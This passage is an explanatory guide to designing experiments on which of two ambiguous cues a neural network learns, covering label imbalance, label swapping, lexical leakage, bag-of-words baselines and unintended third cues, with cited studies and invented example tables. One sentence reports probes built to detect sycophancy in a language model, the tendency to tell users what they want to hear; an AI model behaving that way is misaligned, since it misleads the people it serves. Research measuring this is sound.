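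The same percentage can also represent very different amounts of evidence. Lovering and colleagues used a lowest rate of 0.1% in both their number task and their language tasks, which meant 200 sequences in the first and two sentences in the others. They recorded the lowest rate at which each pretrained model reached near-perfect performance, and found that it fell as the target cue became easier to extract relative to the spurious one (rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5). Therefore, no single threshold for a harmless mismatch can hold across pairs of cues.

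### Errors nobody intended

If ten deliberately added examples can change which cue a network relies on, ten mislabelled examples might do the same, depending on the kind of error. If a sentence contains both cues and an annotator mistakenly labels it 0, neither cue matches the label, so the error adds noise without favouring either.

An error in annotating only one cue does more harm. Suppose an experimenter collects natural sentences, finds "the" by searching the text and the main verb with a parser (a program that analyses grammar), and keeps only sentences on which the two cues seem to agree. The search for "the" makes no mistakes, but the parser has picked the wrong verb in 1% of the sentences kept. In a set of 10,000, 100 sentences then have labels that agree with "the" and contradict the real main verb. These examples favour the surface cue, and there are as many of them as in the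 highest dose in MSGS. Cues that are hard for a network to learn are often hard to annotate too, so such errors will tend to favour the easier cue.

The MSGS runs tested only evidence for the linguistic cue. The same number of examples supporting the surface cue could have a larger or smaller effect, and they would have no effect on a network that already follows that cue.

One can check a training set by counting its examples by cell and label. In a fully ambiguous set, six of the eight counts must be zero. The invented set of 10,000 examples below does not meet this condition.

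| Sentence contains | Labelled 1 | Labelled 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main verb in "-ing" and "the" | 4,985 | 8 |
| Neither | 7 | 4,982 |
| Main verb in "-ing" only | 2 | 9 |
| "The" only | 6 | 1 |

The two cues are poorly matched, even though the main verb gives the right label in 99.70% of these examples and "the" in 99.82%. The 15 stray labels in the top two rows count equally against both cues, so the difference comes from the 18 examples in the bottom two rows, where the cues disagree. "The" gives the right label in 15 of those 18 (83%). An experimenter who finds a set like this should delete the 18 conflicting examples or, failing that, balance them so that each cue is right equally often.

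When a program generates the sentences, it can produce these counts for the whole set. Checking natural text by hand requires a large sample. If a checker reads 300 randomly chosen examples and finds no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 examples without an error.

### Measuring against an optimal classifier

Exact matching is often impossible with photographs or natural text. The alternative is to compare the network with an optimal classifier, as Hermann and colleagues do to separate a cue's predictivity from its availability, their term for how easily a network can pick it up.

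After training, they test the network on a grid of 900 inputs that covers every combination of 30 values of each hidden cue. They call the more available cue the shortcut, *s*, and the other the core cue, *c*. With the network's answers ŷ written as 0 or 1, its reliance on the shortcut is

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{s,i})\right| - \left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|\right)$$

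where *n* is the number of test inputs and *z* is the value of a cue. A network that follows only the shortcut scores 1, one that follows only the core cue scores −1, and one that uses both equally scores 0. A network that gives the same answer to everything also scores 0, because positive and negative values balance across the grid. Subtracting the optimal classifier's reliance gives the bias.

When both cues are right 90% of the time, the optimal classifier uses them equally, so subtracting its reliance from the network's changes nothing. The subtraction matters a great deal when the cues' accuracies differ. Suppose the shortcut is right 85% of the time and the core cue 90%, with the within-class correlation of 0.6 that the researchers used. The optimal classifier's reliance is then about −0.67, so a network that used both cues equally would seem neutral by its raw score but have a bias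 of 0.67 towards the shortcut. If the cues were uncorrelated within each class, the optimal reliance would be only about −0.35, because a weaker cue adds more information when it errs separately from the stronger one. The optimal reliance depends on how the cues' errors are correlated as well as on their predictivities, so the experimenter has to measure both.

For very wide networks with one hidden layer, Hermann and colleagues derive an approximate rule for how a cue's scale and reliability trade off. The network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product of its scale and the distance of its class averages from zero. That distance is 1.04 for a cue that is right 85% of the time and 1.28 for one that is right 90% of the time. By this rule, the network would become more sensitive to the less reliable cue once that cue's scale was about 1.24 times the other's.

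They also applied the comparison to photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and they varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, ResNet-18 classified pictures with matching backgrounds more accurately and pictures with conflicting backgrounds much less accurately. An optimal classifier's accuracy changed far less. Since predictivity could not account for this difference, they inferred that the background was more available than the bird. To test this, they made the background less available by enlarging the bird, removing parts of the background or taking away its colour. Each change raised accuracy on conflicting pictures.

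Two works from 2026 also compare cues on more than predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* scores each cue separately for predictability and availability, and finds that the shortcut in image datasets has lower predictability and higher availability than the other cue. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* argues that a cue is a shortcut only relative to another cue. It gives every cue as many values as there are labels, and assigns irrelevant properties at random so that they don't predict the label.

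### Networks that favour one label

A network may default to one label when the cues don't determine the answer. If the conflict set contains only one kind of item, this default looks the same as relying entirely on one cue. The table shows a network that always outputs 1.

| Conflict set | Answers that agree with cue A | Answers that agree with cue B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items with A only | 100 | 0 |
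| 100 items with B only | 0 | 100 |
| 50 items of each kind | 50 | 50 |

The network behaves identically in all three rows. The Matthews correlation is undefined in the first two, where every item has the same correct label, so it gives no false reading. Experimenters with only one kind of item therefore tend to report accuracy or error rate, neither of which reveals that the labels are all the same. MSGS uses both kinds of item in its test sets and inoculation examples, so the labels stay evenly split.

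Unequal label frequencies in training make this habit more likely, and can even make it correct. Suppose cues A and B again have predictivities of 99% and 95%, but 90% of the training examples have label 1. When A indicates 0 and B indicates 1, the cues favour 0 by about 5.2 to 1, but the label frequencies favour 1 by 9 to 1, so together they favour 1 by about 1.7 to 1. An ideal learner will then answer 1 to every conflict item, even though A is the better cue. This happens whenever label 1 makes up more than about 84% of the training set.

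Lovering and colleagues' design shows how an imbalance can enter unnoticed. They began with equal numbers of "both" and "neither" examples, then replaced some of them with spurious-only examples, which have label 0. If the replaced examples come evenly from the two original cells, a set of 2,000 sentences changes as follows.

| Spurious-only rate | Both (label 1) | Neither (label 0) | Spurious only (label 0) | Label 1 in the whole set | Label 1 where the spurious cue is present |
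|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1% | 990 | 990 | 20 | 49.5% | 98% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 200 | 45% | 82% |
| 20% | 800 | 800 | 400 | 40% | 67% |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 25% | 33% |

A network that cannot learn the target at all does best by following the spurious cue, up to a rate of one third. Above that rate, most sentences with the spurious cue have label 0, so the network does best by always answering 0. At a rate of 50%, always answering 0 is right on 75% of the training set and makes no errors on spurious-only test items. Judged on those items alone, the network would seem to have learned the target.

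Lovering and colleagues list no class weights or other correction for this among their training settings, but they report errors on the other cells, which can expose the problem. The table shows how often five simple rules give the wrong answer in each cell when the target determines the right answer.

| Rule | Both | Neither | Spurious only | Target only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the target | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
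| Follow the spurious cue | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always answer 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Answer 1 only if both are present | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Answer 1 if either is present | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A network that has drifted towards predicting 0 will make errors on the "both" items. For BERT and T5, errors on the "both" and "neither" cells never exceeded a few per cent, so the imbalance does not explain their success on spurious-only items. The network built on GloVe made errors of up to about 60% on these cells in some runs, so its low error on spurious-only items would be hard to interpret.

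In the language tasks, Lovering and colleagues had no target-only sentences to test, and "follow the target" and "answer 1 only if both are present" give identical results in every other cell. A model that passes has stopped treating the spurious cue as sufficient, but it may still require it, and these errors can't show whether it does. This is a real possibility, because in the number task, where the test set included target-only sequences, networks trained on the harder targets did well on the "both" cell but not on target-only items.

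An experimenter can avoid the imbalance in three ways. The first is to take all the replaced examples from the "neither" cell. At a 20% rate this gives 1,000 "both", 600 "neither" and 400 spurious-only sentences, which keeps the labels even. But the spurious cue then appears in 70% of the sentences, compared with 60% in the original design and 50% before any replacement. That may matter, since Lampinen and colleagues found that a property's frequency in training also affects how strongly a network represents it. The second way is to keep the counts and weight the loss, so that at the 50% rate each example with label 1 counts three times. The third, which is best where the material allows it, is to add equal numbers of spurious-only and target-only examples, which keeps both the labels and the cues at 50%.

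### Swapping the labels

In MSGS, label 1 always marks the presence of a cue. Lovering and colleagues likewise give label 1 to examples that contain the target, and say this loses no generality. That is true mathematically, because reversing every label turns one problem into the other, but a trained network may not treat the two problems alike. It may start out favouring one label, and a pretrained model may also respond to the meaning of the label words.

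To counterbalance the labels, the experimenter trains a second network with the labels exchanged, so that sentences with both cues have label 0 and sentences with neither have label 1. Comparing the two runs distinguishes behaviours that look the same in a single run.

| Behaviour | Original labels: A only, B only | Swapped labels: A only, B only |
|---|---|---|
| Follows A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Follows B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
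| Always answers 1 when the cues conflict | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Treats either cue as enough | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Requires both cues | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

With the original labels, a network that defaults to 1 gives the same answers as one that accepts either cue. After the labels are swapped, the first network still answers 1, but the second answers 0. Both networks score zero on a balanced conflict set in either run, so the experimenter needs the four counts behind the score to tell them apart.

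The swap is most useful when only one kind of conflict item exists. A network that always answers 1 will agree with cue A on every A-only item under the original labels and on none under the swapped ones. Its average agreement is 50%, which correctly shows no preference. A network that follows A will agree with it on every item in both runs.

In a further variation, the experimenter gives label 1 to sentences with a main verb in "-ing" and no "the", and label 0 to sentences with "the" and another kind of main verb. The conflict items are then sentences with both cues or neither. This matters if a network detects the presence of a word more readily than its absence. In the original design, every conflict item pits the presence of one cue against the absence of the other, whereas here the conflicting cues are either both present or both absent.

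Each full swap doubles the number of training runs. For MSGS, exchanging the labels in every ambiguous and inoculated task would have added 3,120 runs to the original 3,471. A plan that needs fewer runs is to use the original labels for half the seeds and the swapped labels for the other half, and to report the two halves separately before averaging them.

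## Keeping shared words and sentence frames from deciding the answer

Suppose a network learns to separate sentences with an irregular past-tense verb, such as "The cats slept", from sentences with a present-tense verb, such as "The cats meow". If the test sentences use the same verbs, the network can label them all correctly by memorizing that "slept" goes with label 1 and "meow" with label 0, without learning anything about irregular verbs. Lexical leakage occurs when training and test sentences share words or frames that let the network answer without using the cue under study.

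Leakage can cause a false pass in a single-cue control, and its effect on the conflict score depends on which words recur. If a network has memorised "the vase", the score shifts towards the cue "the", but when irregular verbs compete with title case, a network that has memorised the verbs will seem to prefer grammar.

### How much a classifier can memorise

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how accurate a classifier can be by memorisation alone. They studied probes, small classifiers like the ones Voita and Titov trained on ELMo's internal activity. They assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, much like Voita and Titov's arbitrary tags. Nothing about the language predicts these tags, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. The table gives accuracies for probes on ELMo's first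 layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good on the real tags, but the second is nearly as good on meaningless ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. In another task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

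The highest possible score on random tags is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus the share guessed correctly by chance. A probe that has memorized the tag of every training word scores just over 95% if 95% of the test words occurred in training, but only at chance if none did. Dividing the vocabulary between training and test therefore prevents a probe from scoring well by memorizing each word's tag.

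*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random-tag tasks give each word a fixed tag, which removes the ambiguity of real language and may make the task trivial. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one, so the score depends on the model as well as the probe. These are good reasons not to treat the difference between the two accuracies as a pure measure of the probe, but they don't weaken the case for testing on new words, since high accuracy on familiar words can still come from memory. Memorisation is probably a greater danger in ambiguous-cue experiments, where researchers usually train the whole network, which can memorise far more than a probe can.

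### New frames and new words

As a first precaution, MSGS uses separate templates for training and test sentences. In the running example, the training sentences contrast the main verb ("hating") with a verb deep inside the clause that follows it ("destroyed"). The test sentences contrast the main verb ("impressing") with a verb in a clause attached to the subject ("built"). Recognising a training template, or some key part of it, therefore does not help a network at test time.

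Most tasks use several templates on each side, which makes it harder for a network to rely on a quirk of any one template. Warstadt and colleagues wrote 19 templates for the adjective cue and divided them between training and test. For the cue of whether "the" comes before "a", the sentences generally have four places for articles, which allows six ways of putting "the" first. They divided these between training and test too.

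The second precaution, dividing the words that carry the cue, applies to adjectives and words of the "eager" and "likely" types as well as irregular verbs. The sentences without the cue also need to be controlled. Warstadt and colleagues contrasted irregular past verbs only with plural present-tense verbs such as "meow", which have no ending. If they had included "meows" or "have meowed", a network could have identified some label-0 sentences by the "-s" or "have".

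They did not divide the "-ing" verbs. In the sample training sentences, "hating" occurs with label 1 and "destroying" with label 0, because only certain verbs can introduce a clause with "that". A network might therefore memorise which "-ing" words go with which label. How much this would help at test time depends on how often the same verbs recur with the same labels, which an experimenter can count. The new templates give some protection, but dividing these verbs as well would be safer.

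Some words can't be held back. If the surface cue is the presence of "the", the test sentences must contain "the". The experimenter can still change its position and the words around it. Warstadt and colleagues changed its position.

The third precaution is to avoid words that the network has never seen. Warstadt and colleagues made sure that every word stem in their vocabulary of over 3,000 entries occurred in their models' pretraining text. Otherwise, a model trained on 1 million words might fail on "slept" only because it had never seen the word, and it would look as if the model hadn't learned irregular verbs.

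This check ensures that a stem is present but does not make it equally familiar to every model. A stem that occurs once per million words would occur once in the smallest set of pretraining text and about 30,000 times in the largest. Words that are new in the test are therefore not new to a pretrained model, and some models have encountered them far more often than others. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) found that pretrained models did drastically worse on tests of combining familiar words in new ways when the researchers substituted words absent from the pretraining text, while models without pretraining did not. For MSGS, some prior knowledge of the words is part of what the experimenters wanted to measure, but a claim that a model can apply a rule to entirely unknown words would require a test with invented words.

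### Checking that the network can handle the new frames

A network may be unable to process the new frames, in which case its answers on the conflict set reflect that difficulty rather than a choice between cues. The fourth precaution is to test for this with the auxiliary set, which consists of ambiguous sentences in the test frames. For example, both cues indicate label 1 in "These reports that all students built the school were impressing some children", so a network that follows either cue should answer correctly.

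Here are four invented networks, with Matthews correlations for three sets of test sentences.

| Invented network | Training frames, cues agree | Auxiliary set | Conflict set |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.98 | 0.94 | −0.84 |
| Q | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| R | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| S | 0.98 | −0.90 | −0.86 |

P can handle the new frames, so its conflict score is a fair sign that it follows "the". Q and R have nearly the same conflict score for different reasons. Q is guessing on every sentence in a new frame, so we can't infer from its score how it weighs the cues. R does well on the auxiliary set, so its near-zero conflict score must come from how it uses the cues. Perhaps it follows each about half the time.

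S may have learned to check whether the *first* verb ends in "-ing", but on the conflict set alone it would look like a network that follows "the". The first-verb rule works on the sample training sentences, where the first verb is the main one. In the sample test sentences, the first verb is the subordinate one and exactly one of the two verbs ends in "-ing", so the rule always gives the opposite of the main-verb answer. That answer matches the one from following "the" on the conflict set, but it is wrong every time on the auxiliary set. MSGS varies the position of the clauses across templates, which should make the first-verb rule fail during training, but with fewer templates it could easily work.

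Partial failure can reverse a comparison. Suppose a network guesses on a fraction *g* of the sentences in new frames, with the same fraction in both sets, and follows one cue or the other on the rest. If labels and answers are evenly split, its auxiliary score is about 1 − *g* and its conflict score is about (1 − *g*) times its lean on the sentences it can process. Dividing the conflict score by the auxiliary score estimates that lean.

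| Invented network | Auxiliary score | Conflict score | Estimated lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.95 | −0.57 | −0.60 |
| U | 0.60 | −0.48 | −0.80 |

T relies more on "the" according to the raw conflict scores, but U follows "the" in 90% of the sentences it can process and T in only 80%. This estimate depends on the assumption about guessing and becomes unstable when the auxiliary score is low, so it is better used as a warning about the raw score than as a replacement for it. Researchers should probably also discard the conflict score of any network that scores below the controls' pass mark on the auxiliary set. Warstadt and colleagues used only the single-cue controls to discard runs and plotted the auxiliary results separately.

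As with the ordinary test, a network can pass the auxiliary set by using "the" alone, so a good score there does not replace the single-cue control for the main verb.

### A cheap detector that ignores word order

A simple way to check for leakage is to train a bag-of-words classifier on the same data. The classifier receives only a count of each word in a sentence, so it cannot identify the main verb. If it reproduces a network's apparent preference for the main verb, individual words must be enough to predict the answer.

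1. Train the classifier on exactly the examples the network received.
2. Test it on the conflict set and score it against the main-verb labels.
3. Delete "the" from its vocabulary, then train and test it again.
4. Repeat both runs with counts of adjacent word pairs added.

The first step needs enough data because a classifier with too few examples can miss a leak. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-statistics classifier for toxic text had an AUC of 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5.

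The third step is necessary because "the" fits every training label and is easy for the classifier to use, so it can hide a leak from other words. Suppose a network scores 0.60 on the conflict set, and the bag-of-words classifier scores −0.92 with its full vocabulary but 0.55 without "the". The other words therefore predict most of the main-verb labels, although the full-vocabulary score suggests no leak. A score near zero without "the" would have meant that single words give no net help. These numbers don't prove that the network used the leaked words, but the experimenter should now find the words with the largest weights, divide them between the training and test sets, and retrain.

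A study of question formation shows why the fourth step is needed. In 2005, Reali and Christiansen reported that a model based only on pairs of adjacent words could choose "Is the lady who is there eating?" over "Is the lady who there is eating?" It got 96 of 100 such choices right after training on 10,705 utterances addressed to one-year-olds, none of which was a question of this kind. Counts of single words cannot distinguish the two versions, because both contain the same words.

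Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008), in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, repeated the experiment and got 87 correct choices. They traced 80 of these to the word pairs "who is" and "that is", since every grammatical version contained one of them. In the training text, these pairs came from sentences like "Who is in there?" and "That is a rose", which have no relative clause. When the researchers gave "who" and "that" distinct labels wherever they introduced a relative clause, the model chose correctly in only 18% of cases, chose wrongly in 36% and tied in the rest. Its earlier success was therefore mostly due to English spelling these different uses of "who" and "that" the same way, rather than to learning a grammatical rule.

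Researchers now run similar checks on probes of large language models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) accepts a probe as evidence about a model's internal information only if it beats both a classifier based on words and word pairs and a baseline that always guesses the most common label. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a word-statistics classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUC of the probes trained on the model Gemma to detect sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Those probes may have picked up little more than distinctive wording. By contrast, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that its word-statistics classifier did significantly worse than its main probe on the evaluation data.

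### Reweighting the data left the bias in the models

When a check finds leaked words in a natural data set, one possible remedy is to keep the sentences but change how much each one counts in training. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) tested this on several language tasks in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*. One was SNLI, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. No single word should determine the label, but among SNLI training examples containing "nobody", 2,368 are labeled "contradiction" and only 13 have another label.

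The researchers searched for weights that would make each common word occur equally often with every label. In SNLI, this condition covered 3,866 words. For words, imbalance is the average gap between a label's share and an even split. For pairs of adjacent words, it is the average gap from the label's share in the whole data set. The weights reduced imbalance in three of the four data sets, which are shown in the table. In the fourth, MNLI, imbalance was already low and rose from 0.022 to 0.084.

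| Data set | Words, before | Words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

Serrano and colleagues then checked whether models trained on the reweighted data still relied on the words. For the words most strongly associated with each label, they compared a model's accuracy on test examples where the word appeared with its usual label and examples where it appeared with a different one. A model that does not rely on these associations should be about equally accurate on both.

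After reweighting, RoBERTa-large models trained on SNLI and QQP were still more accurate on the usual labels. In each of the six reweighted runs, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was at most about 1 in 80,000. On QNLI, evidence of bias was mixed before reweighting and absent afterwards. Pretraining could have supplied some of the remaining bias, so the researchers also trained LSTMs from scratch. All of these showed strong evidence of bias on all three data sets, with or without reweighting. These probabilities do not show how much of the accuracy gap reweighting removed, because they measure only the strength of the evidence.

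Serrano and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failure. First, reweighting cannot add variety. To balance "nobody" by weight alone, each of the 13 unusual examples would have to count about 364 times as much as each contradiction, and the model would still train on only 13 of them. Second, balancing single words made word pairs less balanced, so a model could learn the old associations through pairs. For an ambiguous-cue experiment, writing new sentences is therefore a better remedy than reweighting old ones, though word pairs need rechecking after either one.

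### Removing memorisable items widened a gap between models

Leakage can also hide a real difference between models. Researchers who use probes often compare a pretrained model with the same model given random weights. The two sometimes score about the same, which seems to mean that the probe is learning the task by itself. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, suspected that memorisable test items caused the similar scores.

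The researchers examined 17 data sets in which a probe labels a word or phrase from a model's internal activity. In many of them, most test items had also appeared in training with only one label, so a probe could have memorized their labels. Such items made up 89.73% of the test items in EWT, a part-of-speech data set, and 98.06% in OntoNotes, another. The researchers removed these items from the test sets and rescored the same probes. The table gives results for linear probes on BERT, with the accuracies before filtering calculated from the reported percentage drops.

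| Task | Pretrained, before | Random, before | Gap | Pretrained, after | Random, after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (EWT) | 94.4% | 63.5% | 30.9 | 79.7% | 25.9% | 53.8 |
| Names of people, places etc. (CoNLL-2003) | 96.8% | 82.8% | 14.0 | 88.0% | 54.3% | 33.7 |
| Whether two words are grammatically linked (PTB) | 68.9% | 66.3% | 2.6 | 64.5% | 63.1% | 1.3 |

In the first two tasks, the random model lost far more than the pretrained one, and the gap between them grew. This happened in 11 of the 17 data sets. In the third task, filtering removed 68% of the items, but the two models remained nearly equal. With a more flexible probe, the pretrained model led on this task by about seven points after filtering, so the linear probe may have been too simple for it.

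Filtering also changes the mix of test items. Only a tenth of the original EWT items remain, and many contain rare words or words with several possible tags. The 79.7% is therefore a poor estimate of accuracy on ordinary text, although comparing models on the same items is still fair. The effect of filtering can also depend on class balance. In a task on whether two phrases refer to the same thing, where 78% of the test items had the label "no", accuracy with linear probes rose after filtering. Once Ray Choudhury and Kalra balanced the labels, filtering again reduced the random model's accuracy more than the pretrained model's.

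The same filter works on a conflict set when it is too late to divide the vocabulary. Suppose irregular verbs compete with title case, and 60 of 100 conflict items contain verbs from the training set.

| Conflict items (invented) | Number | Answers that follow the verb | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar verbs | 60 | 54 | 0.80 |
| New verbs | 40 | 8 | −0.60 |
| All | 100 | 62 | 0.24 |

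The overall score leans slightly towards grammar. But on the new verbs, the network follows title case in 32 of 40 items. Only the score on the new verbs can count as evidence about irregular verbs as a class.

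## Finding and removing unintended third cues

A network can pass every check on words and frames even when its score depends on something other than the two named cues. Suppose the main subject is nearly always plural when the main verb ends in "-ing", both in training and in the conflict set. The plural subject is then a third cue, and a network that has learned to detect it will appear to follow the main verb, even with new verbs in new frames.

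The sample sentences from MSGS happen to contain an unintended third cue. The training sentence labeled 1 has "weren't" and the one labeled 0 has "was", so a network could separate them by whether the form of "be" is plural. Both sample conflict sentences contain "were", so this network would label both 1 and score zero. But if the sentence about students building the school had been about one student, it would have contained "was", and the network's labels for both sentences would have matched the main-verb rule even though it had not identified a main verb. Four sentences cannot show whether such a pattern runs through a whole data set, so the experimenter has to count how often it occurs.

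Third cues also occur outside language. In one maze experiment, agents that seemed to prefer colour to shape were detecting objects through a single colour channel of the image.

### From a list of candidates to a second task

1. List properties that might go along with either cue. Length, position, word frequency, adjacent word pairs and grammatical number are the usual ones for sentences.
2. Count how often each candidate predicts the label in training, and how often it agrees with each named cue on the conflict set.
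3. Remove or balance any candidate that predicts the training labels.
4. Train a baseline that receives only the candidate, and score it on the conflict set.
5. Repeat the study on another task that shares the named cue but not the candidate.

The templates are a good place to look for unintended third cues. Any feature they hold fixed in sentences with one label but not the other is a candidate.

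In an ambiguous training set the named cues agree on every example, so a candidate that correlates with one correlates equally with the other. Step 2's training count therefore shows only whether learning the candidate would have helped the network fit the training labels. Its conflict count shows which named cue would be credited if the network relied on the candidate. The figures below are invented for the running example, with the conflict labels split evenly.

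| Candidate | Right in training | Agrees with the main verb on the conflict set | Score of a network that follows it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 12 words | 51% | 50% | 0.00 |
| Plural form of "be" | 90% | 90% | 0.80 |
| High average word frequency | 95% | 6% | −0.88 |
| First word is "these" | 85% | 50% | 0.00 |

A network that followed the plural "be" would score 0.80, which looks like a strong preference for the main verb. One that followed word frequency would seem to prefer "the". Length is harmless in this example because it barely predicts the training labels. The word "these" favours neither named cue on the conflict set, but it is still a problem because a network that relied on it would score about zero whatever its preference between the other two.

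These candidates still need checking, even though both named cues are always right in training and none of the candidates is. Hermann and colleagues found that an image classifier could favour a larger circle over a more reliable square, and a model could favour an easy third cue over the named cues in the same way.

Balancing a candidate cue in the training set removes the training signal that would teach the network to use it. Balancing it only in the conflict set prevents reliance on it from being counted as a preference for one of the intended cues, but a network that relies on it will then score near zero, as if it had no preference. It is better to balance both sets where the material allows. Holding the candidate cue constant also works, but the result is narrower, since a study with only plural subjects doesn't test singular ones.

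A baseline score near zero means that the candidate alone cannot account for the network's score. If the baseline scores as high as the network, the candidate is sufficient, though the network may not be using it. Items on which the candidate and the named cue disagree can help show which one the network uses. Suppose the candidate is the plural "be", the named cue is the main verb, and the two agree on 90 of 100 conflict items. The network follows the main verb on 85 of these 90 items but on only 2 of the other 10. Its answers therefore match the main verb on 87 items and the plural "be" on 93. The network follows the plural on 8 of the 10 items where the cues disagree, which points clearly to the plural, but 10 items are few and the experimenter should write more of them.

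### Auxiliaries that differ in number

McCoy and colleagues dealt with two common candidates for a third cue, position and grammatical number, when they designed their question-formation task. They varied the sentence types so that the main verb's auxiliary occurred in different places, which prevents a network from succeeding by always moving the third word, for example.

Controlling for grammatical number took more care. In every training question, the auxiliary at the front agrees with the subject of the main verb, which in these sentences is also the first noun. A network could therefore learn to begin with whichever auxiliary matches the first noun in number. Usually this rule does not distinguish the two auxiliaries, but it does when each has a different subject, as in "the newt who the yaks do see doesn't fly". Only "doesn't" matches "newt", so the network would choose the main verb's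 auxiliary by number alone.

To prevent this, McCoy and colleagues left out every conflict item in which one auxiliary was singular and the other plural. The effect on the score depends on how common such items are. Suppose they make up 40% of a conflict set, and a network matches number where it can and guesses elsewhere. It will choose the main verb's auxiliary in all of those items and in half of the remaining 60%, for a total of 70%. Once the experimenter removes the mismatched items, the figure drops to 50%.

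The exclusion also makes another candidate cue more prominent. McCoy and colleagues had already left out items with two identical auxiliaries, so the pairs that remain in their published examples are "do" and "don't", which differ only in negation. A network that favours auxiliaries without "n't" will choose the main verb's auxiliary in "the newts who don't fly do see my yak" and the first auxiliary in "my yaks that do read don't giggle". If the two kinds of item are equally common, it will choose the main verb's auxiliary 50% of the time. If 70% of the items have the negation in the relative clause, it will do so 70% of the time, which looks like a preference for the main verb. So after removing one candidate, the experimenter has to repeat the counts for the others.

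The table applies the same reasoning to four rules that a network might follow instead of the two named ones.

| Move the auxiliary that… | Does a training question contradict it? | Choice in "the newts who don't fly do see my yak" |
|---|---|---|
| is the third word | Yes, because subjects vary in length | None |
| comes last | Yes: "the newts do see my yak who does fly" becomes a question with "do" | "do" |
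| matches the first noun in number | No | Either |
| does not directly follow "who" or "that" | No | "do" |

The last rule fits the training questions, gives the main-verb answer on this conflict item, and requires checking only the preceding word. A network might learn something like it by avoiding unfamiliar word pairs. Moving "don't" out of "who don't fly" leaves "who fly", a pair the network has had little or no practice writing. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that the frequency of particular word sequences could produce main-verb answers this way, which is one reason they added another task.

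### A preference that vanished in another task

The other task was tense reinflection, in which the network can again rely on either grammatical structure (agreeing with the subject) or word order (agreeing with the most recent noun). The sentences came from the same grammar as the questions but contained inflected verbs such as "reads" instead of pairs such as "does read". The network has no auxiliary to move, so a learned pattern about auxiliaries after "who" cannot help it.

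McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a general bias towards grammatical structure should appear in both tasks, whereas a habit tied to particular word sequences probably would not. They compared ordinary recurrent networks with two designs that build in some form of grammatical tree. In the table, "attention" is a mechanism for looking back at the input. Content-based attention uses the input words to choose where to look, and location-based attention does not. The figures are medians over 100 runs, so they do not show the spread across seeds.

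| Network | Questions: main-verb answers | Tense: subject-agreement answers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network, content-based attention | 64% | 0% |
| GRU, location-based attention | 78% | 0% |
| ON-LSTM, which forms its own approximate trees | 5% | 5% |
| GRU that processes each sentence along its correct tree | 99% | 94% |

The top two networks, the simple recurrent network and the GRU, had looked as if they favoured grammatical structure. On tense, both almost always followed the most recent noun, as did every other network that read word by word and passed the ordinary test. Both had learned the task, since the simple recurrent network got 100% of ordinary test sentences exactly right on tense and the GRU got 81%. All the networks produced a form of the right verb at least 87% of the time, so they were not simply producing the wrong verb.

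McCoy and colleagues concluded that these networks have no general bias towards grammatical structure, and said it remains unclear what bias they do have. Another of their experiments partly answers that question. A GRU keeps the numbers in its internal memory between −1 and 1, while part of an LSTM's memory has no such limit. Unlimited values make counting easier, which in turn makes it easier to keep track of which auxiliary came first. When they limited the LSTM's memory, its main-verb answers rose from 5% to 43%. When they removed the limit from the GRU, its main-verb answers fell from 78% to 54%.

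So the GRU may have chosen the main verb's auxiliary partly because it was worse at tracking position. That would also fit its behaviour on tense, where a network with this weakness could still use the word-order rule because agreeing with the most recent noun requires no counting.

In the tense experiment, the runs that showed networks could learn subject agreement when the data required it covered only GRUs without attention and tree-based GRUs. They did not cover the two networks whose apparent preference vanished, and subject agreement might have been much harder for either of them to learn than the main-verb rule. A network biased towards grammar could still follow the nearest noun if that rule were far easier to learn. The tense result is strong evidence against a bias that operates across tasks, but it does not rule out a weaker bias that an easier rule can override.

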